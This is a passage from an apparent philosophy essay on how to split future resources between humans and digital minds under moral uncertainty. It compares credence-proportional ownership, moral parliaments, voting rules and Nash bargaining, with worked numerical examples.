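The full swap isn't the only deal that would benefit both sides. At p = 50%, the human-centred representative is better off with anything more than her original 0.5% near Earth. Kaczmarek and colleagues choose between contracts using the Nash solution, which here selects the full swap. Lloyd tentatively uses another rule, Position Maximin. Among the efficient deals that neither side would reject, it selects the one that ranks highest for whichever side ranks it lower. Here that deal gives humans 0.75%, the midpoint between 0.5% and 1%. At credences of 10% and 90%, they get 0.55% and 0.95%.

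These tiny human shares depend heavily on the assumption that distant resources are worthless on the human-centred view. Suppose instead that value is linear and a distant unit is worth a fiftieth of a near one. At p = 50%, the human-centred representative would give up at most 25% of all resources, taken from her distant share, for the other side's 0.5% near Earth, because she values those two amounts equally. Humans would then keep at least 25.5% of everything, compared with 1% if they placed no value on distant resources.

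Forethought thinks that different preferences about location would still create opportunities for trade in a technologically mature society. Different preferences about timing could too. If some groups wanted resources soon, for example to help people alive now, and others didn't mind waiting, humans might accept a smaller total in exchange for getting it early. Groups might also trade because they have different attitudes to risks that no technology removes, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

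Superintelligent AI might reduce some obstacles to trade. Forethought suggests it could find mutually beneficial deals at very little cost and make contracts that nobody could break. Even if most people cared little about digital welfare, a minority who did care could pay them to improve it, provided the improvements were cheap enough.

Parties with similar values sometimes have less to gain from trading with each other. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who care about worship but disagree about which deity to worship, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob probably each have more to gain from trading with Claudia than with each other. Likewise, two impartial views that favour filling the galaxies with digital minds, but disagree about which kind, may have little to trade. For views like these, the starting shares affect the outcome more than the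 bargaining does.

Trade also requires that owners can use what they own. Forethought warns that under majority rule, most people could ban an activity that matters greatly to a minority. The impartial side would gain little from holding 40% of all resources if the owners of the other 60% could outlaw digital minds.

### How threats could destroy the gains

Bargaining can also make things worse when one side can make threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice, whereas an ordinary trade would leave them both better off.

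The impartial side is vulnerable to the same tactic, since someone who doesn't care about digital minds could threaten to create suffering ones. Suppose, to use an invented ratio, that a unit of resources spent on causing suffering does 50 times as much harm as a unit spent on happiness does good. Carrying out the threat with 1% of all resources would then cancel the good done by spending half of all resources on happiness.

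Forethought points out that many moral views give bad things more weight than good ones, so even a small chance of threats being carried out could remove much of the expected value of a bargain. Extortion can do damage even if nobody carries out a threat. If people with the correct moral view are less willing to threaten others, they could gradually lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. Forethought doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevents this. It says that it hasn't studied threats in depth and that little has been published on them, partly because discussing threats may make them more likely. It still recommends trying hard to prevent them.

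Threats are easier to rule out when the bargaining represents one person's moral uncertainty than when it is between real groups, which can't stipulate what the other side will do if talks fail. In the Moral Marketplace Theory, if the representatives fail to agree, each spends her share as her own theory recommends. The human-centred view doesn't recommend creating suffering digital minds, so threatening to create them can't improve its bargaining position.

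### Objections to ownership by credence

Proportional division ignores how much is at stake on each theory. Lloyd considers a person with 50% credence in each of two theories, who then moves her credence in one of them to a version with all the stakes a hundred times as high. Under his approach, the division stays the same. In the human and digital case, h would stay at 50% even if the new impartial view implied that every misallocated galaxy was a hundred times as great a loss.

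Lloyd's preferred reply is that theories have no common unit, so it is meaningless to say that one has a hundred times the stakes of another. He compares a total utilitarian with an average utilitarian, who cares about happiness per person. He argues that any fixed exchange rate between the two will make one theory's stakes absurdly large in some cases. He leaves open whether someone could modify his approach to take stakes into account.

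But this reply doesn't fully deal with the base case, where the problem arises without any comparison between theories. On the human-centred view alone, raising h from 0.01% to 50% matters only about a ninth as much as raising it from zero to 0.01%. Jane's case was favourable partly because both theories treated the whole donation as important. On the base-case curve, only the first small slice of resources is important.

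Plant instead replies that stakes can affect the outcome through trade. Suppose you have 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% that it's permissible. Plant imagines your sub-agents agreeing that you will eat the salad and do more charity work later in return. Each gets its way on the issue it cares about more. Trade works if humans want something else that the impartial side can supply, such as the near resources or earlier access, but not if the only thing to divide is one uniform stock.

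Another objection is that these approaches assume the initial shares instead of deriving them. Lloyd's comparison with markets explains why it is useful for representatives to own something, but markets also produce mutually beneficial trades from very unequal starting points. These approaches still need an argument for why a theory with 10% credence should own 10%, especially since theories, unlike people, have no needs or rights of their own.

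When resources come in indivisible pieces, Lloyd proposes a separate lottery for each piece, in which each theory's chance of gaining control equals the credence in that theory. As the pieces become smaller and more numerous, the result approaches a proportional split. If p = 50% and people drew lots separately for each of 20 billion equal galaxies, the human share would almost certainly be within 0.002 percentage points of 50%. The rules for divisible and indivisible resources are therefore consistent, though this doesn't show that credence should set the chances.

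The remaining support for splitting by credence is intuition, which might be unreliable. Lloyd notes that many investors spread their savings evenly over whatever funds a provider offers, so they put four-fifths into bonds when offered four bond funds and one stock fund. Splitting a donation by credence could be a similar habit. Lloyd replies that his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection much better than any intuition he has for splitting money in response to factual uncertainty. Someone without that intuition has little reason to accept h = p, except that the alternatives may have worse problems.

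Ownership by credence also gives sub-agents conflicting incentives about moral inquiry. Plant imagines someone who expects that studying ethics would move her credences from 40% and 60% to 50% each. The first sub-agent would gain resources and the second would lose them, so they would disagree about whether she should study.

Lloyd answers by imagining an infallible oracle that reveals the true moral theory. Each representative is certain that the oracle will vindicate her theory and give it all the resources, so both want to consult it. At p = 50%, each would give up anything less than half of all resources to consult it, because she expects to own everything that remains. But philosophical discussion is fallible. If arguments have tended to move people towards the impartial view, the human-centred representative could be certain that she is right and still expect more discussion to reduce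 her share.

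## Letting a moral parliament vote on the split

In a moral parliament, delegates for the different views have to settle on one human share together, whereas proportional division gives each view's representative her own resources to spend. Nick Bostrom suggested the idea of a moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. The first published sketch was Bostrom's blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009).

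In the sketch, each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for each other's support on issues and then vote, and the person acts on the result. Bostrom imagines someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. Her parliament would mostly serve her own interests, but the utilitarian delegates could give way on most issues to win the ones they think matter enormously. She might donate part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

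Bostrom presented this as a metaphor that seemed roughly right but left a lot open. Readers of the forum LessWrong later tried to make it precise in a thread called *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. In a comment reproduced there, Bostrom says that the imaginary delegates shouldn't blackmail each other, but that he hasn't fully specified this condition and has no rule for setting the agenda.

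Newberry and Ord (2021) gave a fuller statement in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Their main example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in one that forbids pork. The theory in which she has the most credence recommends the pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, because none of the delegates would strongly object to it. They admit that this is a judgement about how the talks would go, since the example lacks the detail for a formal verdict. Such a judgement isn't enough to calculate h, which requires an exact voting rule.

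### Majority voting and the median

Suppose delegates compare shares two at a time, without making deals, and the parliament adopts the share that beats every other. Forty percent of the delegates want humans to have everything, 20% want humans to have 5%, and 40% want humans to have nothing. The middle group might think humans need enough for a splendid civilisation and no more.

A 5% human share beats any larger share with 60% of the vote, from the middle group and those who want humans to have nothing. It also beats any smaller share with 60%, from the middle group and those who want humans to have everything. The human share is therefore 5%.

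This is the credence-weighted median, the ideal of the middle delegate when delegates are lined up from the smallest ideal share to the largest. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median voter's favourite wins whenever preferences are single-peaked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that preferences are single-peaked when the options have a common left-to-right order in which each voter likes options less the further they are from her favourite. Here the options are ordered by the size of the human share.

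In this example, a view with only 20% credence decides the outcome. If the middle group's ideal were 30%, humans would get 30%. Credence in the view that humans should have everything could rise from 40% to 49%, at the middle group's expense, without changing the result. Once it passed 50%, the human share would jump to 100%. Dividing resources by credence would have given humans at least 40% from the start.

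With only two views there is no middle group, so the larger side gets the split it prefers, just as it would if the decision-maker followed her favourite theory. Saturation does not change this. In the base case, raising h from 10% to 100% adds only 0.01 percentage points on the human-centred view and subtracts 90 on the impartial view, but at p = 0.51 the majority still votes for it. A participant in the LessWrong thread made the general point that a theory that slightly favours an option can outvote a marginally less probable theory on which that option is vastly worse.

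A majority vote between two views can choose a moderate share only if the view with more credence has a moderate ideal. For example, on the view that caps the good in human lives but keeps counting the suffering, the best human share might be 20%. If that view had 60% credence, humans would get 20%.

Plurality voting, in which each delegate names one option and the one with the most votes wins, can give a different answer. Suppose 60% credence in human-centred views is divided equally among three versions, with ideal shares of 80%, 90% and 100%, and the other 40% is in the impartial view, whose ideal share is zero. Each human-centred version gets 20% of the vote, so zero wins with 40%. Majority voting between pairs would choose 80%. Newberry and Ord say that their parliament doesn't depend on how we divide morality into theories, because delegates can vote as individuals. That is true when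 all versions of a view favour the same option, but here they favour different ones, so the human-centred delegates would need to make a deal among themselves to defeat zero.

### A lottery that never takes place

Newberry and Ord worry about the tyranny of the majority, and tentatively prefer proportional chances voting. Each delegate casts one vote after negotiating, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If nobody makes a deal in the base case, humans get everything with probability p and nothing otherwise, so at p = 10% their average share is 10%.

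The rule gives large majorities a reason to bargain with small minorities. At p = 10%, the impartial delegates face a 10% chance that digital minds get nothing. If they can remove that risk by conceding 0.01% of resources, expected value on the impartial view rises from 90% to 99.99% of its maximum. The human-centred delegates also gain, because they exchange a 10% chance of everything for a guaranteed share worth 90% of the maximum on their view.

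With a real lottery, 1% credence in the human-centred view and no deal, humans would have a 1% chance of getting everything, although the decision-maker is 99% sure that this is wrong. So Newberry and Ord have the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Bostrom's sketch already included this trick, which he said stops a bare majority from having absolute power and avoids the drawbacks of randomising.

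The trick works only if the delegates never find out about it. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that real politicians would see through it, at least over time, but say we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. The method therefore suits one person's moral uncertainty, but doesn't work for an assembly of people who disagree or for talks between humans and digital minds.

Even with ignorant delegates, it can fail the minority it is supposed to protect. Suppose there are ten human-centred delegates and ninety impartial ones. The ten human-centred delegates and two impartial ones agree to vote for a human share of 0.01%, and the other 88 vote for zero. If the lottery were real, the deal would benefit both sides. Value on the human-centred view would rise from 10% to 10.8%, because there would be a 12% chance of a share worth 90%, and value on the impartial view would rise from 90% to about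 99.999%. But the lottery isn't real, so zero wins with 88 votes and humans get nothing.

Better negotiators would keep bargaining past this deal. If all hundred delegates voted for a human share of 0.0002%, both sides would do even better, and humans would actually receive that share. The minority's protection therefore depends on assuming that talks continue until everyone supports the same option.

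### Deals that both sides prefer to the lottery

The curves from the base case show which human shares could end the talks. The human-centred delegates prefer a certain share to the lottery if u_H is greater than p. The impartial delegates prefer it if 1 − h is greater than 1 − p, or in other words if h is less than p. Solving the first condition for h gives

pk / (1 + k − p) < h < p

With k = 1/90,000, these are the limits, as an illustration:

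| Credence in the human-centred view (p) | Smallest acceptable human share | Largest acceptable human share | Largest divided by smallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.00012% | 10% | about 81,000 |
| 50% | 0.0011% | 50% | about 45,000 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90% | about 9,000 |

More credence in the human-centred view raises both limits, but the ranges overlap so much that both sides accept 1% at all three credences. Both sides prefer any share inside the range to the lottery. Within the range, though, the human-centred delegates prefer larger shares and the impartial delegates prefer smaller ones, and the voting rule doesn't determine which share they should choose.

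Newberry and Ord describe a good compromise as one that leaves everybody almost as happy as if they had got their own way entirely. If "almost" means at least 99% of the maximum on both views, this narrows h to between 0.11% and 1%. But the upper limit is still nine times the lower one, and the range depends on the threshold we choose. To get a single number, the parliament needs a separate bargaining rule. The LessWrong thread suggests the Nash solution, with the lottery as the outcome if talks fail, or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for.

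The range also depends heavily on the human-centred curve. On the power curve, at p = 50%, the smallest acceptable share is less than a trillionth of a trillionth of one percent, because the curve assigns half of the maximum value to a minuscule share. Nobody should take the curve seriously so far from the figure it was meant to fit. At p = 90%, the smallest acceptable share is again about 0.01%.

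If the human-centred view is linear, neither side gains from a deal. The human-centred delegates need at least p, the impartial ones will concede at most p, and both are indifferent between a guaranteed share of p and the lottery. If they vote for their favourite options as a result, the final count gives everything to the larger side. At p = 60%, the parliament could choose 60% or 100%, depending on what its delegates do when they are indifferent.

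Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament finds compromises more easily than maximising expected choiceworthiness does. In their example, two options are each excellent on one theory and barely conscionable on the other, while a third is fairly good on both. Maximising expected choiceworthiness tends to select one of the two extremes. This matters less in the base case, where some compromises score above 99% on both views. If both views use the 0-to-1 scale, choosing the split with the highest credence-weighted total score would usually select a compromise too.

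### When majorities go round in a circle

Newberry and Ord consider the possibility of inconsistent majorities a major theoretical defect of the parliament. Suppose three equally credible theories rank three options in the orders A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever option wins, most delegates would rather have one of the others.

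Every option in a cycle like this comes last for somebody. That can't happen when voters choose a point on a single scale and have single-peaked preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* illustrates this with three bears sharing a pot of porridge. Papa likes it hot, Mama likes it cold, and Baby likes it warm but prefers hot to cold. Nobody ranks warm last, so warm beats both alternatives. Similarly, a delegate whose ideal human share is 0% or 100% prefers 5% to the opposite extreme.

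Some views about the human share might have two peaks. Someone could think it undignified for humans to live as a tiny, pampered minority among much more capable minds, and even worse than having no humans at all. This person would rank 100% first, 0% second and 5% last. Suppose this view has 40% credence, the impartial view has 40%, and a view that ranks 5% first and 100% second has the remaining 20%. Then 100% beats 0% by 60 to 40, 0% beats 5% by 80 to 20, and 5% beats 100% by 60 to 40.

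Cycles can also return when the parliament decides a second issue at the same time, even if every view is single-peaked on the share. Suppose the delegates must also decide whether humans should have a permanent veto over the laws that govern digital minds. Three groups have equal numbers of delegates. The guardians want the veto most, and then a larger human share. The egalitarians also want a larger human share, but care more about preventing the veto. The impartial delegates only want digital minds to have as many resources as possible.

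| Package | Human share | Human veto | Guardians | Egalitarians | Impartial delegates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5% | Yes | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | 10% | No | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | 1% | No | Worst | Second | Best |

If the human share were the only issue, the guardians and egalitarians would agree that a larger share is better, and 10% would win. When the parliament votes on packages instead, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If it votes on two packages and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose a human share of 1%, 5% or 10% by deciding which package comes up last.

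It isn't clear how often cycles would occur in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that if every combination of rankings is equally likely, cycles become more common as the numbers of voters and options grow. Even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Polls taken before and after group discussions also give some evidence that talking helps people see a question along one shared dimension, which makes their preferences more single-peaked. Discussion might therefore help an assembly of real people, but it can't help a moral parliament, because the delegates' views are fixed by definition.

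Newberry and Ord think that avoiding fanaticism almost requires inconsistency. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who showed that every approach to uncertainty about facts is too reckless, too timid or inconsistent across choices. Combining all decisions into one vote would remove the inconsistency, but they think the resulting decision would be too complicated to give much practical guidance.

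### Running a parliament on a computer

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a Moral Parliament Tool for donors. It represents each worldview as a set of numbers between 0 and 1 for the importance of considerations such as animals, future people, justice and avoiding risk. The tool also contains 19 hypothetical charitable projects, each with a profile of whom it benefits, how large its effects would be if it succeeded, and how likely it is to fail or backfire. The tool scores each project on each worldview by combining the project's profile with the worldview's numbers. The user then chooses how many delegates each worldview gets and which rule turns the scores into a budget.

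The rules, which Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains, go well beyond voting. Applying them by hand to the base case gives the following illustrative results:

| Rule | How it works | Human share in the base case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| My Favorite Theory | Follows the worldview with the most credence | 0% or 100% |
| Ranked choice | Eliminates the least popular project in rounds and transfers its votes | 0% or 100% |
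| Borda | Scores each project by how many others it beats on each worldview | 0% or 100% |
| Approval voting | Picks the budget with the most approving delegates | Anything from 0.0044% to 20% |
| Moral Marketplace | Lets each worldview spend its own share | p |
| Nash bargaining | Starts from the Moral Marketplace and looks for deals | p |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Adds up credence-weighted scores | Depends on the common scale |

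The ranked choice and Borda rules always produce extremes here because the tool applies them to whole projects, not to divisions of the budget. Nash bargaining gives p because it starts from the proportional split, which no deal in the base case can improve for both sides. Starting from the lottery would give a different answer.

Under approval voting, the result depends mostly on the approval threshold the user chooses. By default, a delegate approves any budget that achieves at least 80% of what her ideal budget would. In the base case, the human-centred delegates approve any share above 0.0044% and the impartial ones any share below 20%. Every delegate approves the shares between those limits, so credence has no effect there, whether p is 1% or 99%. Raising the threshold narrows the range until, at about 99.67%, only the frontier's midpoint, h = 0.33%, is left.

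Someone could use the tool to choose the human share. Rethink Priorities' *distributing movement building resources* describes new functions that adapt it to other allocation problems, and *Navigating donation dilemmas* says that users can do this by editing a spreadsheet. They would need to change the default curve, which values a project's funding at the square root of the amount. On that curve, 0.01% of resources would achieve only 1% of the human-centred maximum, compared with 90% in the base case. The tool also considers budgets only in fixed steps. With steps of 10%, for example, the smallest human share above zero would be 10%, which would leave out most of the interesting compromises.

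Rethink Priorities' own trial shows how much the rule matters. The organisation built a parliament to resemble the effective altruism community, gave about two-thirds of the delegates to utilitarian worldviews, and asked it to divide money among nine projects. My Favorite Theory strongly favoured reducing global catastrophic risks. Expected choiceworthiness split the money between AI safety and shrimp welfare, and ranked choice gave it all to shrimp welfare. Approval voting, the Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining spread it widely. Rethink Priorities says the general pattern doesn't depend on diminishing returns. Its team also reported struggling to agree on the numbers that describe each project and worldview, so the trial is better evidence about the rules than about where to donate.

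### Early experiments with voting agents

Researchers have also used voting between moral theories to train software. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, put simple agents in grid worlds based on the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. They split each agent's credence between a utilitarian theory, which counted all harms, and a deontological one, which counted only harms the agent caused.

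One of their methods was "Nash voting", named after the Nash equilibrium rather than the Nash bargaining solution. Each theory had a sub-agent with the same number of votes to use for or against actions, and the program weighted the votes by credence. When there was only one decision, both sub-agents used all their votes, so the theory with more credence won no matter how many people were on the track. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and didn't know how many people the second would involve, the sub-agents sometimes saved votes, and the stakes made some difference.

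In another grid world, the agent could let the trolley hit a crowd, divert it towards two people, or stop it by pushing a large man onto the track. Diverting it was a compromise, second-best on both theories, but apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never chose it. It chose the option favoured by the theory with more weight, as majority voting does when there are only two views.

Ecoffet and Lehman's alternative, variance voting, calculates votes from each theory's actual preferences, rescaled to have equal variance, so sub-agents can't vote tactically. This method chose the compromise when the credences were close. But when they added a "doomsday" button that neither theory would ever press, the agent switched to doing nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. Doomsday was so bad on the utilitarian theory that opposing it used up much of the theory's voting strength.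 Adding a terrible option to the debate about h could similarly change the human share, even if nobody wants that option.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) treats the choice between theories as a problem of social welfare and proposes methods that resist fanaticism. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), theories that people believe more take strict priority, and a separate procedure settles the choice when theories rank equally.

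Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a theory's weight should depend on the situation. Consequentialist theories, for example, assume that an agent can accurately predict the effects of its actions, which is often false. Szabo and Modgil show that adjusting for this can violate the seemingly commonsense principle that if every theory prefers one option to another, the overall ranking should too. For the human share, their proposal might mean giving the impartial view less weight when it's hard to predict how well digital minds will live. But this difficulty is uncertainty about the facts, so it belongs in the estimate of D, not in p.

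## Nash bargaining between the views

When moral views bargain over the human share, a wide range of shares may be better on both views than no deal. In the base case at p = 50%, delegates in a moral parliament would take anything from about 0.0011% to 50% over a lottery for everything. The mathematician John Nash published a rule in 1950 for choosing one point from a range like this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply a weighted version of it to moral theories. With two views, it selects the h that makes this product as large as possible:

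(u_H − d_H)^p × (u_I − d_I)^(1 − p)

Here d_H and d_I are the values for the human-centred and impartial views if there is no deal, which is the disagreement point. Each bracket is therefore one view's gain from a deal. With more than two theories, the product has one factor per theory, raised to the power of the credence in that theory. An option is eligible only if it leaves no theory worse off than at the disagreement point.

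Multiplying the gains favours options that benefit both sides. Kaczmarek and colleagues compare an option that gives two equally weighted bargainers gains of 4 each with one that gives them 2 and 6. The totals are equal, but the first product is 16 and the second is 12. An option that gives one side no gain has a product of zero, however much the other side gains.

Nash showed that his original, unweighted rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

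- Rescaling a bargainer's values doesn't change the outcome.
- No other available option is better for one bargainer and at least as good for everyone else.
- Bargainers in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that would not have won doesn't change the winner.

The weighted version keeps all the conditions except the third, which it drops because a theory with more credence should have more influence. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves also mentions the strategic justification that several plausible bargaining procedures lead self-interested players to Nash's solution. Since moral theories don't negotiate, this justification matters less for them than for real negotiators.

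### Bargaining without a common scale

Because of the first condition, the formula needs no intertheoretic comparison, meaning we don't have to say how large a step on one view is relative to a step on the other. If we multiply all the values on the impartial view by 1,000, the product for every share grows by the same factor, 1,000^(1 − p), so the same share still maximises the product. Adding a constant to a view's values makes no difference either, because it cancels out when we subtract the disagreement value.

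The formula also gives the same answer if we split one view into two identical copies and divide its credence between them, because their exponents add up to the original credence.

The drawback is that the formula ignores whether far more is at stake under one theory than under another. Greaves imagines someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. If the only options are to eat meat or not, and the disagreement point is a lottery weighted by credence, the formula recommends eating meat with 90% probability. The recommendation would be the same if eating meat were as bad as murder under the second theory.

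But stakes within a theory can still affect the result when there are more than two options. In the base case, the first 0.01% of resources matters much more on the human-centred view than the next 10%. Unlike proportional division, the Nash bargaining formula takes this into account.

### Two linear views

The simplest disagreement point assumes the worst split on each view, so d_H and d_I are both 0. If both views are linear, u_H = h and u_I = 1 − h, and the formula maximises

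h^p × (1 − h)^(1 − p)

The maximum is easier to find after taking logarithms, which turn the product into p ln(h) + (1 − p) ln(1 − h). At the maximum, a small change in h makes no difference to this sum, so

p / h = (1 − p) / (1 − h)

which gives h = p.

For example, if p = 60% and h = 60%, giving humans one more percentage point of resources raises human-centred value by about 1.67% and lowers impartial value by 2.5%. Weighted by 60% and 40%, the gain and loss are both 1%, so there is no reason to move in either direction.

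Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a closely related result, their Proposition 1. Suppose two theories disagree about which of two options is better, lotteries between the options are available, and the disagreement point is the worst outcome on each theory. The Nash solution is then a lottery in which each theory's favourite option is chosen with probability equal to the credence in that theory. If value is linear in resources, dividing the resources in the same proportions is exactly as good as the lottery on both theories.

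They apply this to James, a donor torn between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. If both theories are linear in money and he has 70% credence in the one that favours fighting poverty, the formula allocates 70% of his budget to poverty and 30% to animals. This supports h = p only for linear views, but it doesn't assume that each theory owns a share of the resources from the start.

### Solving the base case

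In the base case, u_H = (1 + k)h / (h + k), with k = 1/90,000. Keeping both disagreement values at 0 and applying the same method gives

(1 − p)h² + kh − pk = 0

This equation has one positive solution. As an illustration, these are the human shares for three versions of the human-centred view:

| Credence in the human-centred view (p) | Linear | Base case | Power curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
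| 10% | 10% | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.33% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.99% | 9.3% |

In the base case, each view reaches at least 99% of its maximum at all three credences. At p = 50%, the solution is the midpoint of the frontier, where both views reach 99.67%.

The base-case shares follow a simple approximation. Unless h is tiny, human-centred value falls short of its maximum by about k/h, and impartial value falls short by h. The formula roughly minimises the credence-weighted sum of these two shortfalls, which gives

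h ≈ √(k × p / (1 − p))

The odds in favour of the human-centred view are p / (1 − p). Raising p from 10% to 90% multiplies these odds by 81 but the human share by only about 9.

The square root also reduces the effect of disagreements about how much humans need. If the resources are 20 billion galaxies, the base case gives humans about 66 million of them at p = 50%. If a single galaxy were instead enough for humans to achieve 90% of the maximum human-centred value, k would be two million times smaller, but the human share would fall only by a factor of about 1,400, to 47,000 galaxies. Giving humans these extra galaxies sacrifices little value on the impartial view and raises human-centred value from 90% to more than 99.999% of its maximum.

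On the power curve, u_H = h^0.0114, and the solution is

h = 0.0114p / (0.0114p + 1 − p)

This is the share humans would get on a linear view if we multiplied the credence in it by 0.0114 before bargaining. The human share is larger than in the base case because human-centred value levels off later.

These results are open to Lloyd's objection that caution about risk shouldn't reduce a theory's share. In his square-root example, the theory with 60% credence gets less than 60% of the money whether bargaining starts from a lottery or from the worst outcomes. Lloyd says the formula gives it half in both cases. That is about right for the lottery, but from the worst outcomes the formula gives it three-sevenths, or 43%.

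Lloyd also objects that the formula works only for theories that rank gambles by their expected value, while some theories give extra weight to the worst possible result. A person might oppose any gamble with humanity's survival, however good the odds and the prize, without thinking that a small guaranteed share is nearly as good as having everything. No curve of the kind used here can represent this view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the restriction "a little awkward" and say they don't know how to remove it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness has the same limitation.

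### What happens if there is no deal

Taking the worst split on each view as the disagreement point describes an outcome that couldn't occur, because humans can't end up with both nothing and everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt allow such points because they judge a disagreement point only by the answers it leads to. Lloyd prefers to derive it from an independent idea of what each theory is entitled to. His approach avoids a circularity, since anyone who already knows which answers are satisfactory has less need of a formula.

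The choice has large effects, as these illustrative results for the base case show:

| Disagreement point | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst split on each view | 0.11% | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| Lottery that humans win with probability p | 0.036% | 0.33% | 2.95% |
| Contest that humans are 99.99% sure to win | 16% | 32% | 63% |
| Division in proportion to credence | 10% | 50% | 90% |

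Economists call this kind of lottery a random dictator. Greaves uses it as the disagreement point when applying bargaining to a moral parliament. This fits Newberry and Ord's version of the parliament, where delegates who can't make a deal expect a lottery between their favourite options.

When bargaining starts from the lottery, the human share is roughly proportional to the odds rather than to their square root, so raising p from 10% to 90% makes it about 81 times as large. Credence enters the calculation twice, as the chances in the lottery and as the exponents. Someone who uses both should explain why credence ought to count twice. If we keep the lottery but give both views equal exponents, the human shares are about 0.11%, 0.33% and 1.0%, almost the same as when bargaining starts from the worst splits. Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid the issue by using equal exponents, so credence affects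 only what each theory owns at the start.

The third row describes a conflict in which the winner takes everything. Humans have a 99.99% chance of winning, so without a deal, the expected value on the human-centred view is 99.99% of its maximum. On the base-case curve, a guaranteed human share of 10% has the same value. At p = 50%, the formula gives humans 32%. They give up about two-thirds of the resources to remove a one in 10,000 risk of losing everything, because those resources add very little value for them. But they still keep almost a hundred times as much as when bargaining starts from the worst splits, because they have so little to gain from a deal.

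This disagreement point makes sense when humans and digital minds are negotiating, because there is a fact about what would happen if the talks failed. The exponents would then stand for something like bargaining skill. The disagreement point makes much less sense for a single person's moral uncertainty, because whether humans would win a war has no bearing on whether the human-centred view is true.

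If bargaining starts from a proportional division, h stays equal to p, as before, so the formula adds nothing to the case for ownership by credence.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also suggest "doing nothing" as the disagreement point. Leaving the resources unused would mean no humans and no digital minds, which is worse on the impartial view than a world with only humans, whose well-being also counts. The efficiency gap between humans and digital minds, which disappeared when we rescaled the impartial view, now affects the result. With two linear views at p = 50%, humans get 50.4% if digital minds are 120 times as efficient as humans. If digital minds are only twice as efficient, humans get everything, because replacing an empty universe with a human one is already a large gain on the impartial view.

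A related problem arises if the disagreement point is the worst outcome among all the options, because a terrible option can then change the disagreement point and, with it, the choice among the others. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant-maker who receives three reasonable applications and a fourth that proposes injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals. The fourth plainly should not affect the choice among the other three.

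For example, suppose we add the option of filling the universe with suffering digital minds. On the impartial view, let this be 100 times as far below the all-human world as the all-human world is below the all-digital one. Humans get nothing, so it is no better than h = 0 on the human-centred view. At p = 50%, merely adding this option shifts resources from digital minds to humans. The human share rises from 50% to 100% if both views are linear, and from 0.33% to 3.3% in the base case.

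To prevent this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest considering only the worst outcomes among efficient options, which are those that can't be improved on one view without becoming worse on another. This excludes the suffering universe and restores the earlier results. With this restriction, the worst splits are probably the best starting point for a single unsure person who doesn't accept ownership by credence, because they count her credence once and don't depend on who would win a fight.

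### Adding a linear human-centred view

So far, the whole human-centred credence has gone to a single version of the view. Suppose you instead have 30% credence in the saturating human-centred view, 20% in the linear human-centred view and 50% in the impartial view. The disagreement point is again the worst split on each view. The formula now maximises

u_H^0.3 × h^0.2 × (1 − h)^0.5

where u_H is the base-case curve. The human share is about 28.6%. Ignoring the saturating view completely gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), which is also 28.6%. The saturating view has more credence than the linear human-centred one, but including it raises the human share by only about 0.001 percentage points.

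The saturating view has almost no effect on the split because a human share of 28.6% already gives 99.997% of its maximum value. Raising that share to 50% would increase value on this view by less than 0.002%, while value on the linear human-centred view would rise by 75% and value on the impartial view would fall by 30%. The formula depends on percentage changes in each view's gain, weighted by credence, so the two linear views determine the result.

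Even a little credence in the linear human-centred view therefore makes a large difference. In this illustration, the credence in the impartial view stays at 50%:

| Saturating human-centred view | Linear human-centred view | Human share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0% | 0.33% |
| 49% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 10% | 16.7% |
| 30% | 20% | 28.6% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

Moving one percentage point of credence makes the human share six times as large. Whether the number of humans matters, as well as how well they fare, is therefore more important than the exact shape of the saturating curve. A person who is unsure whether the number matters can't just use an average curve, and rounding a 1% credence down to zero can distort the split.

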